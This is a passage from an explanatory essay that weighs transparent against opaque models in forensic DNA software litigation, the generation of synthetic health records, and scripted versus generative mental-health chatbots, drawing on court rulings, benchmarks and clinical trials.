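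The Federal Judicial Center reports that outside audits found problems in FST's code with "meaningful impact for individual cases". The city no longer uses FST. A reader could not have found the change in the equations or in the validation study, which had tested a different program.

STRmix has had coding faults too. One affected 60 cases in Queensland, and analysts issued new ratios in 24 of them. STRmix's makers reply that the changes were minor and that the laboratory amended all 24 statements before the cases reached court. Gill and colleagues say an independent analyst has inspected the code three times without finding a fault that affects its results, although he criticised some of the programming as risky. In the Netherlands, DNAxs is a software suite that includes a program based on EuroForMix. Users and developers reported 521 bugs in its first three years, none of which affected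 a reported conclusion.

Most bugs in forensic software seem to be harmless, but no one can say in advance which ones are. The confidentiality agreements discourage people from looking for them. After Adams testified about his review of STRmix's code in another case, a lawyer for STRmix threatened to sue him for disclosing confidential information. They resolved the dispute without a lawsuit.

### *United States v. Anderson*

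In October 2019, Pennsylvania police searched Hunter Anderson's home and found a pistol in a bag that also held his ID and two loaded magazines. Anderson was on parole and could not legally possess a gun. The state laboratory found DNA from several people on the pistol but could not say whether any of it was his. Cybergenetics ran the laboratory's data through TrueAllele and reported a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion.

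Anderson asked the trial judge to exclude this result. Under *Daubert*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision, federal judges must decide whether an expert's method is reliable enough for a jury to hear about it. After a two-day hearing, the judge admitted the evidence. Anderson pleaded guilty but kept his right to appeal the ruling.

He lost the appeal on 26 March 2026. Writing for three judges of the Third Circuit, Bove (2026), in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, considered five factors:

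| Factor | What persuaded the court |
|---|---|
| Can people test the method? | Laboratories can make mixtures from known people and see whether TrueAllele gets them right |
| How often is it wrong? | A 2014 study found false positives in 0.005% of comparisons; the government's expert put manual analysis at 2% to 6% |
| Do standards govern it? | FBI-linked scientists issued guidelines in 2015, and two standards bodies followed in 2020 |
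| Have other scientists reviewed it? | Anonymous reviewers had approved eight of the 42 validation studies |
| Do experts in the field accept it? | About 400 organisations had used it, and American courts had admitted it in 37 cases |

Anderson argued that he could not test TrueAllele properly without its source code. Bove disagreed and refused to authorise what he called "a fishing expedition". He reasoned that the defence already had the algorithm, the use of a computer running TrueAllele, the DNA data from the case and about 27,000 other profiles, as well as a log of changes and bug fixes. With these, its experts could have looked for samples on which the program failed. He also noted that one of them had read some of the code for an earlier case but identified no specific fault at the hearing.

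He took the question of fairness seriously but thought a reliability hearing was the wrong place to address it. Such a hearing isn't a way of obtaining documents, and prosecutors have separate duties to disclose evidence that helps the defence. The court had to decide only whether the trial judge had acted within his discretion in finding the method reliable enough, not whether 11.5 trillion was correct. It left any flaws for cross-examination, which never took place before a jury because Anderson had pleaded guilty.

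The argument about testing is partly convincing, because a defendant who has the program can learn a lot about it by running it on thousands of profiles. But a change log lists only the changes a company knows about and chooses to record, and the change to FST was undisclosed.

The government's expert estimated that only one person in 146 trillion would match the gun as strongly as Anderson did. Nobody has tested 146 trillion people, so this figure must come from a calculation, which could be wrong if the program or its assumptions were wrong in this case. The 0.005% error rate came from counting and is a far better guide to how often the program errs.

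Bove was also too generous when he called the results of five other programs "similar" to TrueAllele's. The expert, Mark Perlin, who founded Cybergenetics and invented TrueAllele, published them in Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*:

| Program | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| likeLTD 5.5 | 1,710 |
| Lab Retriever | 2,300 |
| LRmix | 111 million |
| likeLTD 6.3 | 2.56 trillion |
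| EuroForMix | 17.2 trillion |

The highest ratio is ten billion times the lowest, but all five support the conclusion that Anderson's DNA was on the gun. EuroForMix, which models peak heights as TrueAllele does, came very close to 11.5 trillion. Lab Retriever and LRmix are easier to follow than TrueAllele, but they discard information in the peak heights, and their low ratios show how much this can weaken the evidence. A ratio of 2,300 might be enough when the other evidence against a suspect is as strong as it was here, but it would not be enough for a suspect whom police found only by searching a large database.

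None of these ratios shows how the DNA got there. A person's DNA can end up on a gun because they handled it, or because someone else carried the DNA there on a glove. Gill and colleagues warn that treating a ratio about the source of DNA as if it were about what the suspect did can lead to miscarriages of justice.

### The case for independent verification

In New Jersey, Paul Caneiro's lawyers made a broader argument than Anderson's. Caneiro faced four murder charges, and two laboratories had used STRmix on the evidence. Sellitti and Lerer argued that STRmix is a safety-critical system, like the software in aircraft or medical pumps, because an error could deprive someone of their liberty. Engineers in those fields expect people independent of the developer to verify that the program does what its written requirements say and to validate that it meets its users' needs.

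On this view, testing the program on known mixtures is not enough, because the tests cover only a small part of the cases it might have to handle. Letting a defendant's expert read the code for a few days would not be enough either. Mats Heimdahl, a computer scientist who has worked on collision-avoidance software for aircraft, testified that most failures in safety-critical systems come from badly chosen requirements, not coding errors. A program can meet its designers' requirements exactly and still be unsafe on samples they never considered.

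For example, the lawyers said that one of the laboratories, Bode Technology, had not validated STRmix on any sample as complex as those it analysed in the case. Only two of its tests went as low as a contributor who left 25 picograms of DNA and made up 5% of the mixture. Bode had not tested mixtures from relatives, although the victims were members of one family.

Lemieux (2025), in *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro*, admitted the evidence after twelve days of testimony and argument. He observed that the defence's computer scientists called a full review essential but had not carried one out for the hearing. They had read the supporting documents, "called it lacking, and gone no further". He found none of the samples beyond STRmix's capabilities. Perlin makes the same point about TrueAllele, asking why anyone would spend ten years reading code when they could run the program on data.

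This reply is convincing against someone who only suspects a bug, but less convincing against the argument about independence, because a defendant can hardly be expected to carry out a review that would take a team of engineers months. In 2016, a panel of scientific advisers to President Obama asked for testing by groups with no stake in the outcome. In December 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, still found too little public data for an outside assessment of probabilistic genotyping. Bove replied that the law doesn't require such an assessment.

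Other courts have split on access to the code. Prosecutors in New Jersey had used TrueAllele to link Corey Pickett to a revolver and a ski mask, and in 2021 a state appeals court sided with him. He had to show a "particularized need" for the code, according to Criminal Legal News' *New Jersey Appellate Court Holds Defendant Entitled to Source Code*. In December 2025, Oklahoma's highest criminal court upheld the conviction of a man who had never received the source code of a third program, BulletProof, according to NonDoc's *Court of Criminal Appeals allows use of 'BulletProof,' probabilistic genotyping software program* (2026).

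An easier check is to write a second program from the same model and compare the results. The Netherlands Forensic Institute could do this for EuroForMix because its model is public. The institute wrote its own version, DNAStatistX, in a different programming language, and the two programs produce ratios of the same order of magnitude when given the same data and options. If one of them contained a serious coding error, the results would probably differ, unless both teams had made the same mistake. This comparison wouldn't reveal a flaw in the shared model, but it can catch coding errors that can't be found by reading the equations. Anyone could do the same for STRmix, whose equations are also public, although copying all its details would be a large job.

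Repeating the validation tests after every change to a program would also have helped with FST. Laboratories can do this without access to the code, as long as a rule requires it and someone independent checks that they comply.

### Opaque alternatives

Learned models can already do one part of the interpretation, which is estimating how many people contributed to a mixture. A model trained by the Netherlands Forensic Institute was more accurate than both the usual method of counting alleles and the institute's earlier tool. Such models produce an estimate within seconds, but this one needs a large set of known mixtures from the same laboratory. A general version for other laboratories was less accurate, though still better than counting alleles. Neither model shows how it arrives at its estimate, so researchers have added a post hoc method to explain the predictions.

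Using an opaque model here is less risky than using one for the whole calculation, because an analyst can try several numbers of contributors and see how much the ratio changes. Recent versions of STRmix can also combine the results for two consecutive numbers, such as three and four.

Gill and colleagues describe no opaque model that produces the final likelihood ratio for a court. They mention a comparison of EuroForMix with machine learning on another type of DNA marker but don't report the result. How much better an opaque model would perform, if at all, is therefore unknown, as it is for NET-VISA. An opaque network would have to outperform the transparent models on the same known mixtures, including faint ones and ones from relatives. It would also have to produce a likelihood ratio and not just a probability that the suspect contributed, since that probability would depend on how many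 true contributors its developers had put in the training data.

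## Generating synthetic patient records

NET-VISA and the DNA programs use generative models to judge evidence, but such models can also produce new data. Britain's medicines regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), has used one to create records of fictitious patients, which it offers through its research data service, the Clinical Practice Research Datalink (CPRD).

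CPRD's real records come from 2,400 general practices and cover 65 million people, according to HDR UK's *Clinical Practice Research Datalink*. Researchers have to apply for access and can use the records only for approved studies. *Generating and evaluating cross-sectional synthetic electronic healthcare data* (Wang, Myles and Tucker, 2021) gives several reasons for offering artificial records as well. Developers could get them sooner, test competing software on the same data, and add patients from groups that the real records cover poorly.

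One serious error would be to expose a real patient. Removing names is not enough to prevent this. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that postcode, sex and date of birth could single out 87% of Americans. An artificial record can also match a real person by chance, which matters most if that person has a rare disease and lives in a named region.

The other serious error would be to distort the relations between diseases, drugs and measurements. Suppose a program predicts strokes but ignores atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that makes strokes more likely. Testing the program on real records would expose this flaw. But if the artificial records had lost the link between atrial fibrillation and stroke, the program would pass a test on them. A developer who had only those records couldn't tell that the link was missing, and doctors might then rely on the program.

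### Why CPRD chose a Bayesian network

Explainability was an explicit reason for the choice of model here, unlike in NET-VISA. Tucker and colleagues, at CPRD and Brunel University London, wanted to see biases in the real data so that they could deal with them at each stage. They argued that unwanted correlations are hard to identify in a neural network because it does not represent the relations between variables explicitly. They also valued the flexibility of Bayesian networks, which can handle missing values and be extended to records that change over time. Wang and colleagues recommend considering a transparent method first whenever there is a choice, because people may not understand or trust the logic behind data from a black box.

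Tucker and colleagues did not test a neural generator, so their paper cannot show what transparency cost.

### Learning from incomplete records

The researchers took 23 facts about each of 122,328 patients, including age, smoking, blood pressure and whether the patient had had a stroke or heart attack. Their algorithm alternates between using the current network to estimate the missing values and looking for arrows and probabilities that fit the completed data better. They ran it on several samples of the records and noted how often each arrow appeared.

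The ratio of total to "good" cholesterol was missing for 88% of patients, and body mass index for 16%. Deleting every incomplete record therefore discarded at least 88% of the patients and noticeably changed the distribution of ages. Doctors probably measure cholesterol mainly in people they are worried about, so a missing value is itself informative.

The researchers tried two ways of keeping this information. In one, they added "missing" as a possible value for categorical variables, such as smoking, and gave each numerical variable an extra yes-or-no parent that recorded whether it had been measured. In the other, a second algorithm found six hidden variables, which are unrecorded influences that would explain why several recorded facts vary together.

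Hidden variables brought some distributions, such as body mass index, closer to the real ones, but they made the model harder to interpret. One hidden variable has arrows to strokes and heart attacks, kidney disease, type 2 diabetes, cholesterol and variable blood pressure. A doctor might guess that it represents damaged blood vessels, but the algorithm doesn't label it. Another has an arrow to a patient's age, which no hidden medical condition can cause. The model with hidden variables also produced far fewer missing values than the real data contain, so its records would be an easier test for software than real ones.

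When generating patients, users can fix some values in advance, for example to produce only women or only people over 65.

### Checking the links

When Tucker and colleagues checked the arrows against medical research, the link between region and impotence was a surprise. So was the lack of a clear connection between systolic blood pressure and treatment for high blood pressure. They suggested that the connection might be unclear because the measurement covers both normal and high readings. Successful treatment could also hide it by bringing patients' blood pressure back to normal.

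A clinician who doubted this could compare treated and untreated patients in the real records. If the algorithm had missed a real connection, the researchers could have added it. The researchers who built the model checked the network and accepted it without reporting any changes, but they describe no separate review by clinicians.

Their explanation for the link between region and impotence, that smoking rates differ between regions, is also questionable. The network already links smoking to impotence, so if smoking fully explained the regional difference, the algorithm should not have added a direct link between region and impotence. Recorded smoking status may be too crude to capture the whole effect of smoking, or the explanation may be wrong. Anyone can raise this question after looking at the graph, but a plausible explanation can lead people to stop investigating too early, as it did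 with the data scientists who accepted the false ages.

### How well the 2020 records matched

The real and artificial records did not differ significantly on any of the 18 categorical variables. The five numerical variables matched less closely. In the version with hidden variables, three of them differed at the usual 5% level even in samples of 1,000, though the researchers used a more lenient 1% level here. The gap between the real and artificial cumulative distributions was small for age, at most 2.5 percentage points, but reached 7.9 points for the cholesterol ratio.

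Matching each column separately would not preserve the link between atrial fibrillation and stroke. The researchers therefore also compared combinations of variables, using samples of 1,000 real and 1,000 artificial patients:

| Variables compared together | Number of combinations | Share with no detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 253 | 75.4% |
| 3 | 1,771 | 66.5% |
| 4 | 8,855 | 58.6% |

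Even if the artificial records were perfect, about 5% of the combinations would fail a test at the 5% level by chance. About a quarter of the pairs failed. The researchers suggest that the network's simplified structure may explain why larger combinations did worse. In *Meet the Trailblazer* (Myles, 2025), CPRD's director describes high-fidelity synthetic data as "indistinguishable from real data", which is a stronger claim than these results support.

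Tucker and colleagues also trained three kinds of classifier to predict strokes and heart attacks. Models trained on real records and models trained on artificial ones gave similarly shaped accuracy curves. The researchers compared the curves using a Granger test, which economists use to test whether one time series helps to predict another. Nearly all the results were highly significant, but this is weak evidence. The researchers used two kinds of curve, one that always rises from 0 to 1 and one that usually falls. Curves of the same kind follow the same general course, so one can predict another quite well even if one model is clearly worse.

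To assess privacy, the researchers counted artificial records identical to a real patient's. By their definition, the match rate was 1.6% when the comparison used 100,000 real patients and 1.0% when it used two million. Many of these matches may be harmless, since a healthy young man with few recorded measurements could match thousands of people. Unusual patients are at greater risk. In each comparison, between 13 and 53 artificial records were outliers that each pointed to a single real patient. The researchers proposed finding such records and deciding whether to remove them before release. They left simulated attacks on the data for later work.

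In June 2020, CPRD released a cardiovascular dataset from this project with 499,344 artificial patients. It called the dataset a proof of concept, but also claimed in *New synthetic datasets to assist COVID-19 and cardiovascular research* (2020) that such data could replace real records in complex statistical analyses.

### Comparisons on German cancer records

More recent studies test transparent and neural generators on the same data. *Evaluating quality in synthetic data generation for large tabular health datasets* (Escudié, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) uses a million cases, each with ten columns, from Germany's cancer registries. The researchers tuned most of the generators for this dataset before comparing them.

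The transparent model was PGM, a graphical model similar to a Bayesian network but without arrows. The other models included two diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic records step by step, and an adversarial network. They also included a variational autoencoder, which compresses records into a few numbers and learns to reconstruct them, and a language model that writes each record as text.

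In the table, the pair error is the average difference between real and artificial frequencies for pairs of columns in the data. The table's last two columns give the share of impossible records. A cancer record contains a full diagnosis code and a shorter version of it, so a record with a full code for breast cancer and a short code for prostate cancer counts as impossible. A record of a man with ovarian cancer does too.

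| Generator | Type | Pair error | Codes disagree | Cancer impossible for sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrivSyn | Statistical, not neural | 0.0000 | 0.08% | 0.00% |
| TabDDPM | Diffusion | 0.0006 | 1.07% | 0.02% |
| TVAE | Autoencoder | 0.0015 | 21.13% | 0.19% |
| PGM | Graphical model | 0.0020 | 93.48% | 7.97% |
| TableDiffusion | Diffusion | 0.0028 | 24.93% | 0.02% |
| CTGAN | Adversarial | 0.0031 | 46.41% | 0.57% |
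| GReaT | Language model | 0.0073 | 0.00% | 0.00% |

PGM matched each column almost perfectly, but the two diagnosis codes in its records contradicted each other so often that the model probably had no direct link between them. A person looking at the graph would notice a missing link at once. In a Bayesian network, an arrow from the full code to the short one would need a table of only 556 rows, each matching a full code to its short code. Generating only the full code and deriving the short one from it would be even simpler. The benchmark tested automatic tuning, which barely changed PGM's results, so it shows how a transparent model performs when nobody inspects and corrects it.

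Tuning mattered far more for the neural generators than for the graphical model, PGM. With default settings, TabDDPM's pair error was 0.0475, more than 20 times PGM's. A team without the time or computing power for hundreds of tuning runs might therefore get better results from PGM.

GReaT generated no impossible combinations, but this is less impressive than it looks because a generator can avoid impossible patients by leaving out unusual ones. GReaT reproduced 73% of the real pairs of values, while PGM reproduced 97%. Escudié and colleagues did not tune GReaT, and they used only 10,000 cases for it because it required so much computation.

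Impossible records may also do less harm than expected. *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data* examined 12 large datasets and found that invented records were often very common but mostly did not make prognostic models worse. However, "invented" records can include plausible patients who are absent from the real data. And although a model can learn to predict well from data with some absurd records, software that checks prescriptions for errors would raise false alarms on every one.

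Synthetic records can also get the overall frequency of a disease wrong. In an American health survey, 4.2% of people had had a heart attack. *SynthCraft* reports that two adversarial networks produced rates of 3.1% and 2.6% and a diffusion model produced 7.4%, even though the three models had similar general fidelity scores.

### Accuracy and privacy in Alzheimer's research

In *Benchmarking privacy and utility in synthetic tabular cohorts for Alzheimer's disease research*, Winzell, Arvidsson and colleagues (2026) measured privacy, which Escudié and colleagues did not, as well as usefulness. They used 18 facts about each of 2,430 participants in an American study and set aside a fifth of the participants. They then trained classifiers on artificial records and tested them on the real participants set aside.

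The next table shows results for one type of classifier, which predicted the participants' diagnosis and whether they had abnormal levels of amyloid, a protein linked to Alzheimer's. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column gives the share of real participants whose record was closer to an artificial record than to any other real one. Winzell and colleagues aimed to keep this share below 9%.

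| Source of training data | Type | Diagnosis | Amyloid | Too close to an artificial record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real participants | | 0.869 | 0.868 | |
| Synthpop | Decision trees | 0.863 | 0.868 | 52.6% |
| DataSynthesizer | Bayesian network | 0.857 | 0.860 | About 30% |
| CTGAN | Adversarial | 0.798 | 0.764 | Under 9% |
| TabPFN | Pretrained transformer | 0.762 | 0.880 | Under 9% |
| DataSynthesizer, ε = 100 | Bayesian network with added noise | 0.852 | 0.741 | Under 9% |
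| TableDiffusion, ε = 100 | Diffusion with added noise | 0.702 | 0.750 | Under 9% |
| DataSynthesizer, ε = 5 | Bayesian network with more noise | 0.650 | 0.513 | Under 9% |

The Bayesian network scored about 0.01 lower than real data on each task, a much smaller drop than the adversarial network's. With so few patients, using a transparent model did not reduce accuracy, but the records were much less private. TabPFN's high amyloid score may be an artifact of the classifier, since another type of classifier scored only 0.622 on the same records.

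The neural generators may have looked private because they had learned too little. Winzell and colleagues think the dataset was too small to train them properly. On a second set of participants, TabPFN gave 94% of its artificial patients abnormal amyloid, although the real share was 30%. CTGAN and TabPFN also fell short on privacy on that set, because an attacker who already knew some facts about a person could use the generators' records to infer others more often than the researchers' threshold allowed.

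Another test measures whether an attacker can tell if a particular person's record was in the training data. In *Improving Clinical Validity in Synthetic Electronic Health Record Generation Using Best-of-N Sampling*, such attacks on two adversarial networks did no better than chance. But when the researchers kept only the most realistic-looking records from one of them, many were suspiciously close to real patients' records, so passing one privacy test is not enough. None of these studies reports a privacy measurement for a language model that writes patient records.

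### What a privacy guarantee costs

The ε in the table comes from differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can affect what a generator produces. For any possible output,

Pr(output | this patient's record) ≤ e^ε × Pr(output | any other record in its place).

If ε is 1, changing one patient's record can make an output at most 2.7 times as likely. At 5 the factor is 148, and at 100 it is about 10⁴³, so an ε of 100 gives no real protection. DataSynthesizer meets the limit by adding random noise when it builds the network. At ε = 5, its records were almost useless for predicting amyloid. TableDiffusion at ε = 1 was no better, with scores of 0.537 for diagnosis and 0.544 for amyloid. The same amount of noise should distort the records less for a database as large as CPRD's, where each probability rests on thousands of patients.

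A Bayesian network makes one source of leakage easy to see. Suppose its table for strokes has a row for women over 90 with lupus, and the data contain only one such woman, who had a stroke. The row would give a probability of 1 and reveal her stroke. The owner of the data can count how many patients each row is based on and merge the rows with too few. A neural network has no rows to count, so its owner must test the finished records or add noise during training. Counting doesn't protect against every attack, but it takes little effort, and the owner can do it before generating any records.

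Privacy also depends on who gets the records. Researchers must sign a data sharing agreement to receive the 2020 dataset, and HDR UK lists a wait of one to two months, so artificial records have not removed all the delay. Lawyers are unsure whether records like these still count as personal data, a question that the MHRA commissioned a report to examine, DARE UK's *Are synthetic health data ‘personal data’?*

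### What CPRD uses now

CPRD still works with Bayesian networks. Draghi's *Detect and Mitigate Bias in Patient Data Using Synthetic Data Generators*, a set of undated slides that cites research from January 2024, describes a prototype web application called EMULATE. Organisations could use it to make artificial versions of their own tables without writing code. It uses methods based on Bayesian networks and reports on the privacy and usefulness of the results.

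Myles recalls that researchers first saw synthetic data mainly as a way to protect privacy, but her team also wanted to use it to correct biases in real records. In a test described by Draghi, adding artificial patients from under-represented ethnic groups raised the accuracy of stroke and heart attack predictions from 79.5% to 83%.

For simpler purposes, CPRD offers "medium-fidelity" datasets that copy the structure and format of its databases. CPRD (2023) recommends one of them for training people and testing analytical tools. A mistaken link between two diseases matters little if someone is only checking whether their program can read the files.

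Other groups have chosen opaque generators for health data. *Anonymized but Useful Synthetic Tabular Health Data* describes the release of 745,380 artificial records for assessing the risk of falls. The researchers picked a diffusion model because it offered the best balance of usefulness and privacy. A classifier trained on the artificial records scored 0.56, compared with 0.61 for one trained on real data. Errors in artificial control groups for clinical trials could make a useless drug look effective. For generating these groups, *Synthetic data as external control arms in scarce single-arm clinical trials* reports that adversarial networks gave more robust results than Bayesian networks in preliminary work.

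*Synthetic data for development of AI as a medical device* (Reich, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) presents advice from an expert group that the MHRA helped to convene. The paper names transparency as a core principle, along with fidelity and representativeness. However, it is not official guidance, and the MHRA has not required transparent generators. A company might satisfy the transparency principle by documenting how it made its data, even with an opaque model.

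EMULATE generates records from a transparent model, but its users may not be able to see or correct the links in the model's network. Its advertised features include reports on privacy and usefulness but no display of the network.

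## Scripted and generative chatbots in mental health care

Developers can inspect artificial patient records before anyone uses them, but a mental health chatbot's reply goes straight to the user, who may be too distressed to judge it. Often nobody else reads the reply.

One way to prevent bad replies is to use a scripted chatbot, in which people write every sentence in advance and rules or a small classifier choose which one to send. This is an extreme form of the transparent alternative to a learned generative model, because the program cannot produce a sentence that nobody wrote.

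The best-known example was Woebot, which launched on Facebook Messenger in 2017, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). It led users through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and question the thoughts that make them feel worse.

### One exchange with a scripted chatbot

Suppose a user types that she has argued with her sister and feels awful. An invented chatbot, simpler than Woebot but built along similar lines, might follow these rules:

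| What the program detects | What it sends | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| A clear intention to harm herself or someone else | A list of helplines | The exercise stops |
| Low mood and a relationship problem | "It sounds as if you're feeling low and having trouble in a relationship. Is that right?" | If she agrees, the exercise begins; if not, she picks her problem from a list |
| Agreement | "What thought is upsetting you most?" | She types the thought |
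| Any typed thought | "Does your thought do any of these things?", with a list of common errors in reasoning | She picks one |
| The choice "predicting the future" | "What would you tell a friend who made this prediction?" | She types an answer |

In a CBT exercise, a user might write that her sister will never speak to her again, recognise this as a prediction, and come up with a more balanced thought. These exercises are unusually well suited to scripts because the user does the reasoning herself, so the program doesn't need to understand what she wrote.

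Clinicians can read every sentence in a scripted chatbot before release. If the program recognises six moods and 15 kinds of problem, the second rule has 90 versions, which would take perhaps an hour to check. Ten steps with four choices each allow about a million different conversations, too many to read, but a test program can follow every link and confirm, for instance, that the helplines never lead straight back into an exercise. By contrast, a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^141 possible replies of 30 tokens. If a scripted reply causes problems, developers can find the rule that produced it and change only that rule.

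Nobody can review in advance what users will type to a scripted chatbot. The classifier that interprets their messages may itself be an opaque model, and when it makes a mistake, the chatbot sends an approved reply that doesn't fit the message. If a user writes that her sister died in March, the chatbot might classify this as a relationship problem and ask what is going wrong in the relationship. It also can't help someone who asks whether her new tablets are making her feel worse, unless a writer anticipated that question.

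According to Woebot Health, Woebot caught some of these mistakes by asking users whether it had classified their problem correctly. This works when the program misunderstands a message about a quarrel, but not when the classifier misses a suicidal message, because nothing then prompts the program to ask about suicide.

Scripts also take a lot of manual work and can become tedious. *Neural Conversational Agent for Weight Loss Counseling* warns that predefined responses tend to sound unnatural, impersonal or repetitive, and that this makes such chatbots less effective.

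### Why Woebot's makers kept to scripts

When Woebot appeared, language models could not yet hold a useful conversation, so scripts were the obvious choice. They also seemed to work. In the first trial, *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression*, college students used either Woebot or written information for two weeks. Depression fell significantly in the Woebot group, but the trial did not confirm that Woebot reduced anxiety more than the written information did.

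Once better language models existed, the company had to decide whether to use them. In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025) worried that a model might go beyond its instructions, or state something false that a user then acted on. They were also concerned that developers train these models to give direct, helpful answers, whereas a therapist tries to help people reach their own conclusions. A chatbot that gives advice could undermine the therapy even when the advice is harmless.

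The company wanted to control what Woebot could send, and a script that people could read was one way to do that. Neither of the two worries is about explaining how the program chose a reply.

### Testing Woebot with a language model

In October 2023, Campellone and colleagues, all at Woebot Health, randomly assigned 160 adults to use one of two versions of the program for two weeks. Of these, 79 were assigned a scripted version and 81 a version that used language models. The trial excluded anyone who had a suicide plan, intended to attempt suicide, or had attempted suicide in the past year.

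The second version still restricted the conversation. A classifier checked every message for signs of danger, and flagged messages never reached a language model. Another classifier steered people back if they wandered off topic. The instructions to the model prohibited diagnosis and medical advice, and software checked each reply for banned words before sending it. Both versions offered the same few exercises.

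| Measure | Scripted | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, on a scale from 8 to 32 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Bond with the chatbot, on a scale from 1 to 5 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Problems summarised correctly, according to users | 69% | 98% |
| Sessions per person | 12.7 | 10.7 |
| Exchanges per person | 342 | 267 |
| People with at least one message flagged as concerning | 17% | 25% |
| Serious adverse events, or any caused by the program | 0 | 0 |

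The difference in how well the two versions summarised users' problems is too large to be chance. But the 69% comes from scripted-version users' own answers when the program asked whether it had understood them, so they caught its mistakes as they happened. Correcting those mistakes may account for some of their additional exchanges. The two groups were about equally satisfied, and about two-thirds of each thought they had the generative version.

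After the trial, researchers from the company that built the product read all 2,207 generated replies and found none that broke their rules. Four were still undesirable. Three were in Spanish, after a user typed a Spanish word. The fourth went to someone who had mentioned only a hangover, and said that drinking too much can mean "having a good time and creating memories". The rules covered diagnosis, medical advice, offensive language and off-topic answers but not clinical judgement, so the review found only that the model had obeyed a short list of prohibitions.

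Campellone and colleagues acknowledge that the trial was too small to establish differences between the versions. It also provides little information about rare harms. If the language-model version seriously harmed one user in 27, there would still be about a 5% chance of no such harm occurring in a trial with 81 users. The researchers also reported no measure of depression or anxiety, so the trial can't show which version helped people more.

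### The Therabot trial

Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College, generates its own replies. One of its creators, Nicholas Jacobson, described its development to advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), his team first trained models on peer-support forums and psychotherapy transcripts. The results were unsafe or ineffective, so experts wrote new training material based on CBT. These experts could influence what Therabot's users would read but, unlike Woebot's writers, could not decide the exact words.

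*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, tested Therabot on 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot, and the rest went on a waiting list. Users' symptoms fell by an average of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for eating concerns, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026).

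Those percentages include any improvement that would have happened without treatment. The effect sizes are more informative because they compare the two groups. *Development, system design, safety, and performance metrics of a conversational agent* reports effect sizes of 0.627 to 0.903 standard deviations. If the scores follow a normal curve, the average Therabot user did better than about 73% to 82% of the people on the waiting list.

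These effects are substantial, but a waiting list is an easy comparison to beat. People on it know they are getting no treatment, while Therabot's users received daily prompts and could expect to feel better. Some of the benefit might have come from that attention, or from users writing about their feelings. A scripted chatbot might have produced much of the same improvement.

Jacobson told the FDA's advisers that staff in the trial monitored all messages in near real time and stepped in when necessary. They intervened if a reply was harmful or not based on evidence, according to an Associated Press report quoted in Information for Practice's *Regulators struggle to keep up with the fast-moving and complicated landscape* (2025). The good results therefore apply to a chatbot supervised by staff, and Dartmouth's researchers warn that generative chatbots can become dangerous in a crisis without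 clinicians' oversight.

In the cost formula, such monitoring catches more errors but makes each review more expensive. If a million users each sent ten messages a day and a reader spent ten seconds on each message, the service would need about 3,500 people working eight-hour shifts. Reading only the conversations that software flags costs far less. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, a small study of another generative chatbot, 8% of participants set off an alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours, and none of these participants needed further contact. This arrangement works only if the software detects the dangerous messages.

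### Why Woebot closed

Woebot Health retired its app on 30 June 2025. According to *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (Aguilar, 2025), its founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for marketing authorisation, which had been a problem even before the company considered generative AI. Language models then created a second problem, because the FDA had issued no guidance on how to test products that used them. Darcy kept a team of nine to build something new that would not need the FDA's approval.

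Having a readable script evidently didn't make authorisation affordable, even though the FDA had given a related Woebot product for postpartum depression a "breakthrough" designation in 2021. Clinicians can read a script to see what a program might send, but only a trial can show whether patients get better. The FDA's rules for non-AI digital therapies require well-controlled clinical trials as well as software checks.

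Darcy was an executive explaining her own company's decision. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* gives another cause, a growing preference for more flexible generative systems. Both explanations could be true, but neither suggests that Woebot closed because its scripts had harmed people.

Joe Braidwood, the founder of a generative competitor, Yara AI, closed his app later that year, citing safety concerns. In Behavioral Health Business' *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns* (2025), he describes AI as dangerous, "not just inadequate", for someone in crisis. Money was also a factor. Fortune (2025) reports that Yara had run out of funds in July, although Braidwood was reluctant to approach an interested investor while he had these concerns.

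### How American regulators treat generative products

By November 2025, the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, but none that used generative AI for a mental health condition. That month it asked its advisers about a hypothetical device, a language model that doctors could prescribe to adults with major depression who were not in therapy.

The advisers thought the software could reach people who wait for care or get none. They also worried that it might miss signs of danger, give unsafe advice, or behave differently after updates. They wanted trials with a stronger comparison than a waiting list, counts of the emergencies the software missed, and gradual testing that began under clinicians' supervision. They considered sale without a prescription much riskier, especially if the software also made the diagnosis. They wanted considerably stronger evidence for use in children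 and adolescents.

The FDA followed this with a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices of all kinds, which FDA (2026) announced on 18 August. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency considers it impractical to test every possible input. It suggests assessing these products somewhat as medicine assesses clinicians, first with tests of knowledge and safe behaviour, then with evidence from real or realistic conditions. This is close to Alex John London's view that doctors should trust what careful testing supports, whether or not anyone can explain it. But the paper isn't official guidance. In early November 2026, after hundreds of comments, the FDA still had to develop a policy, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

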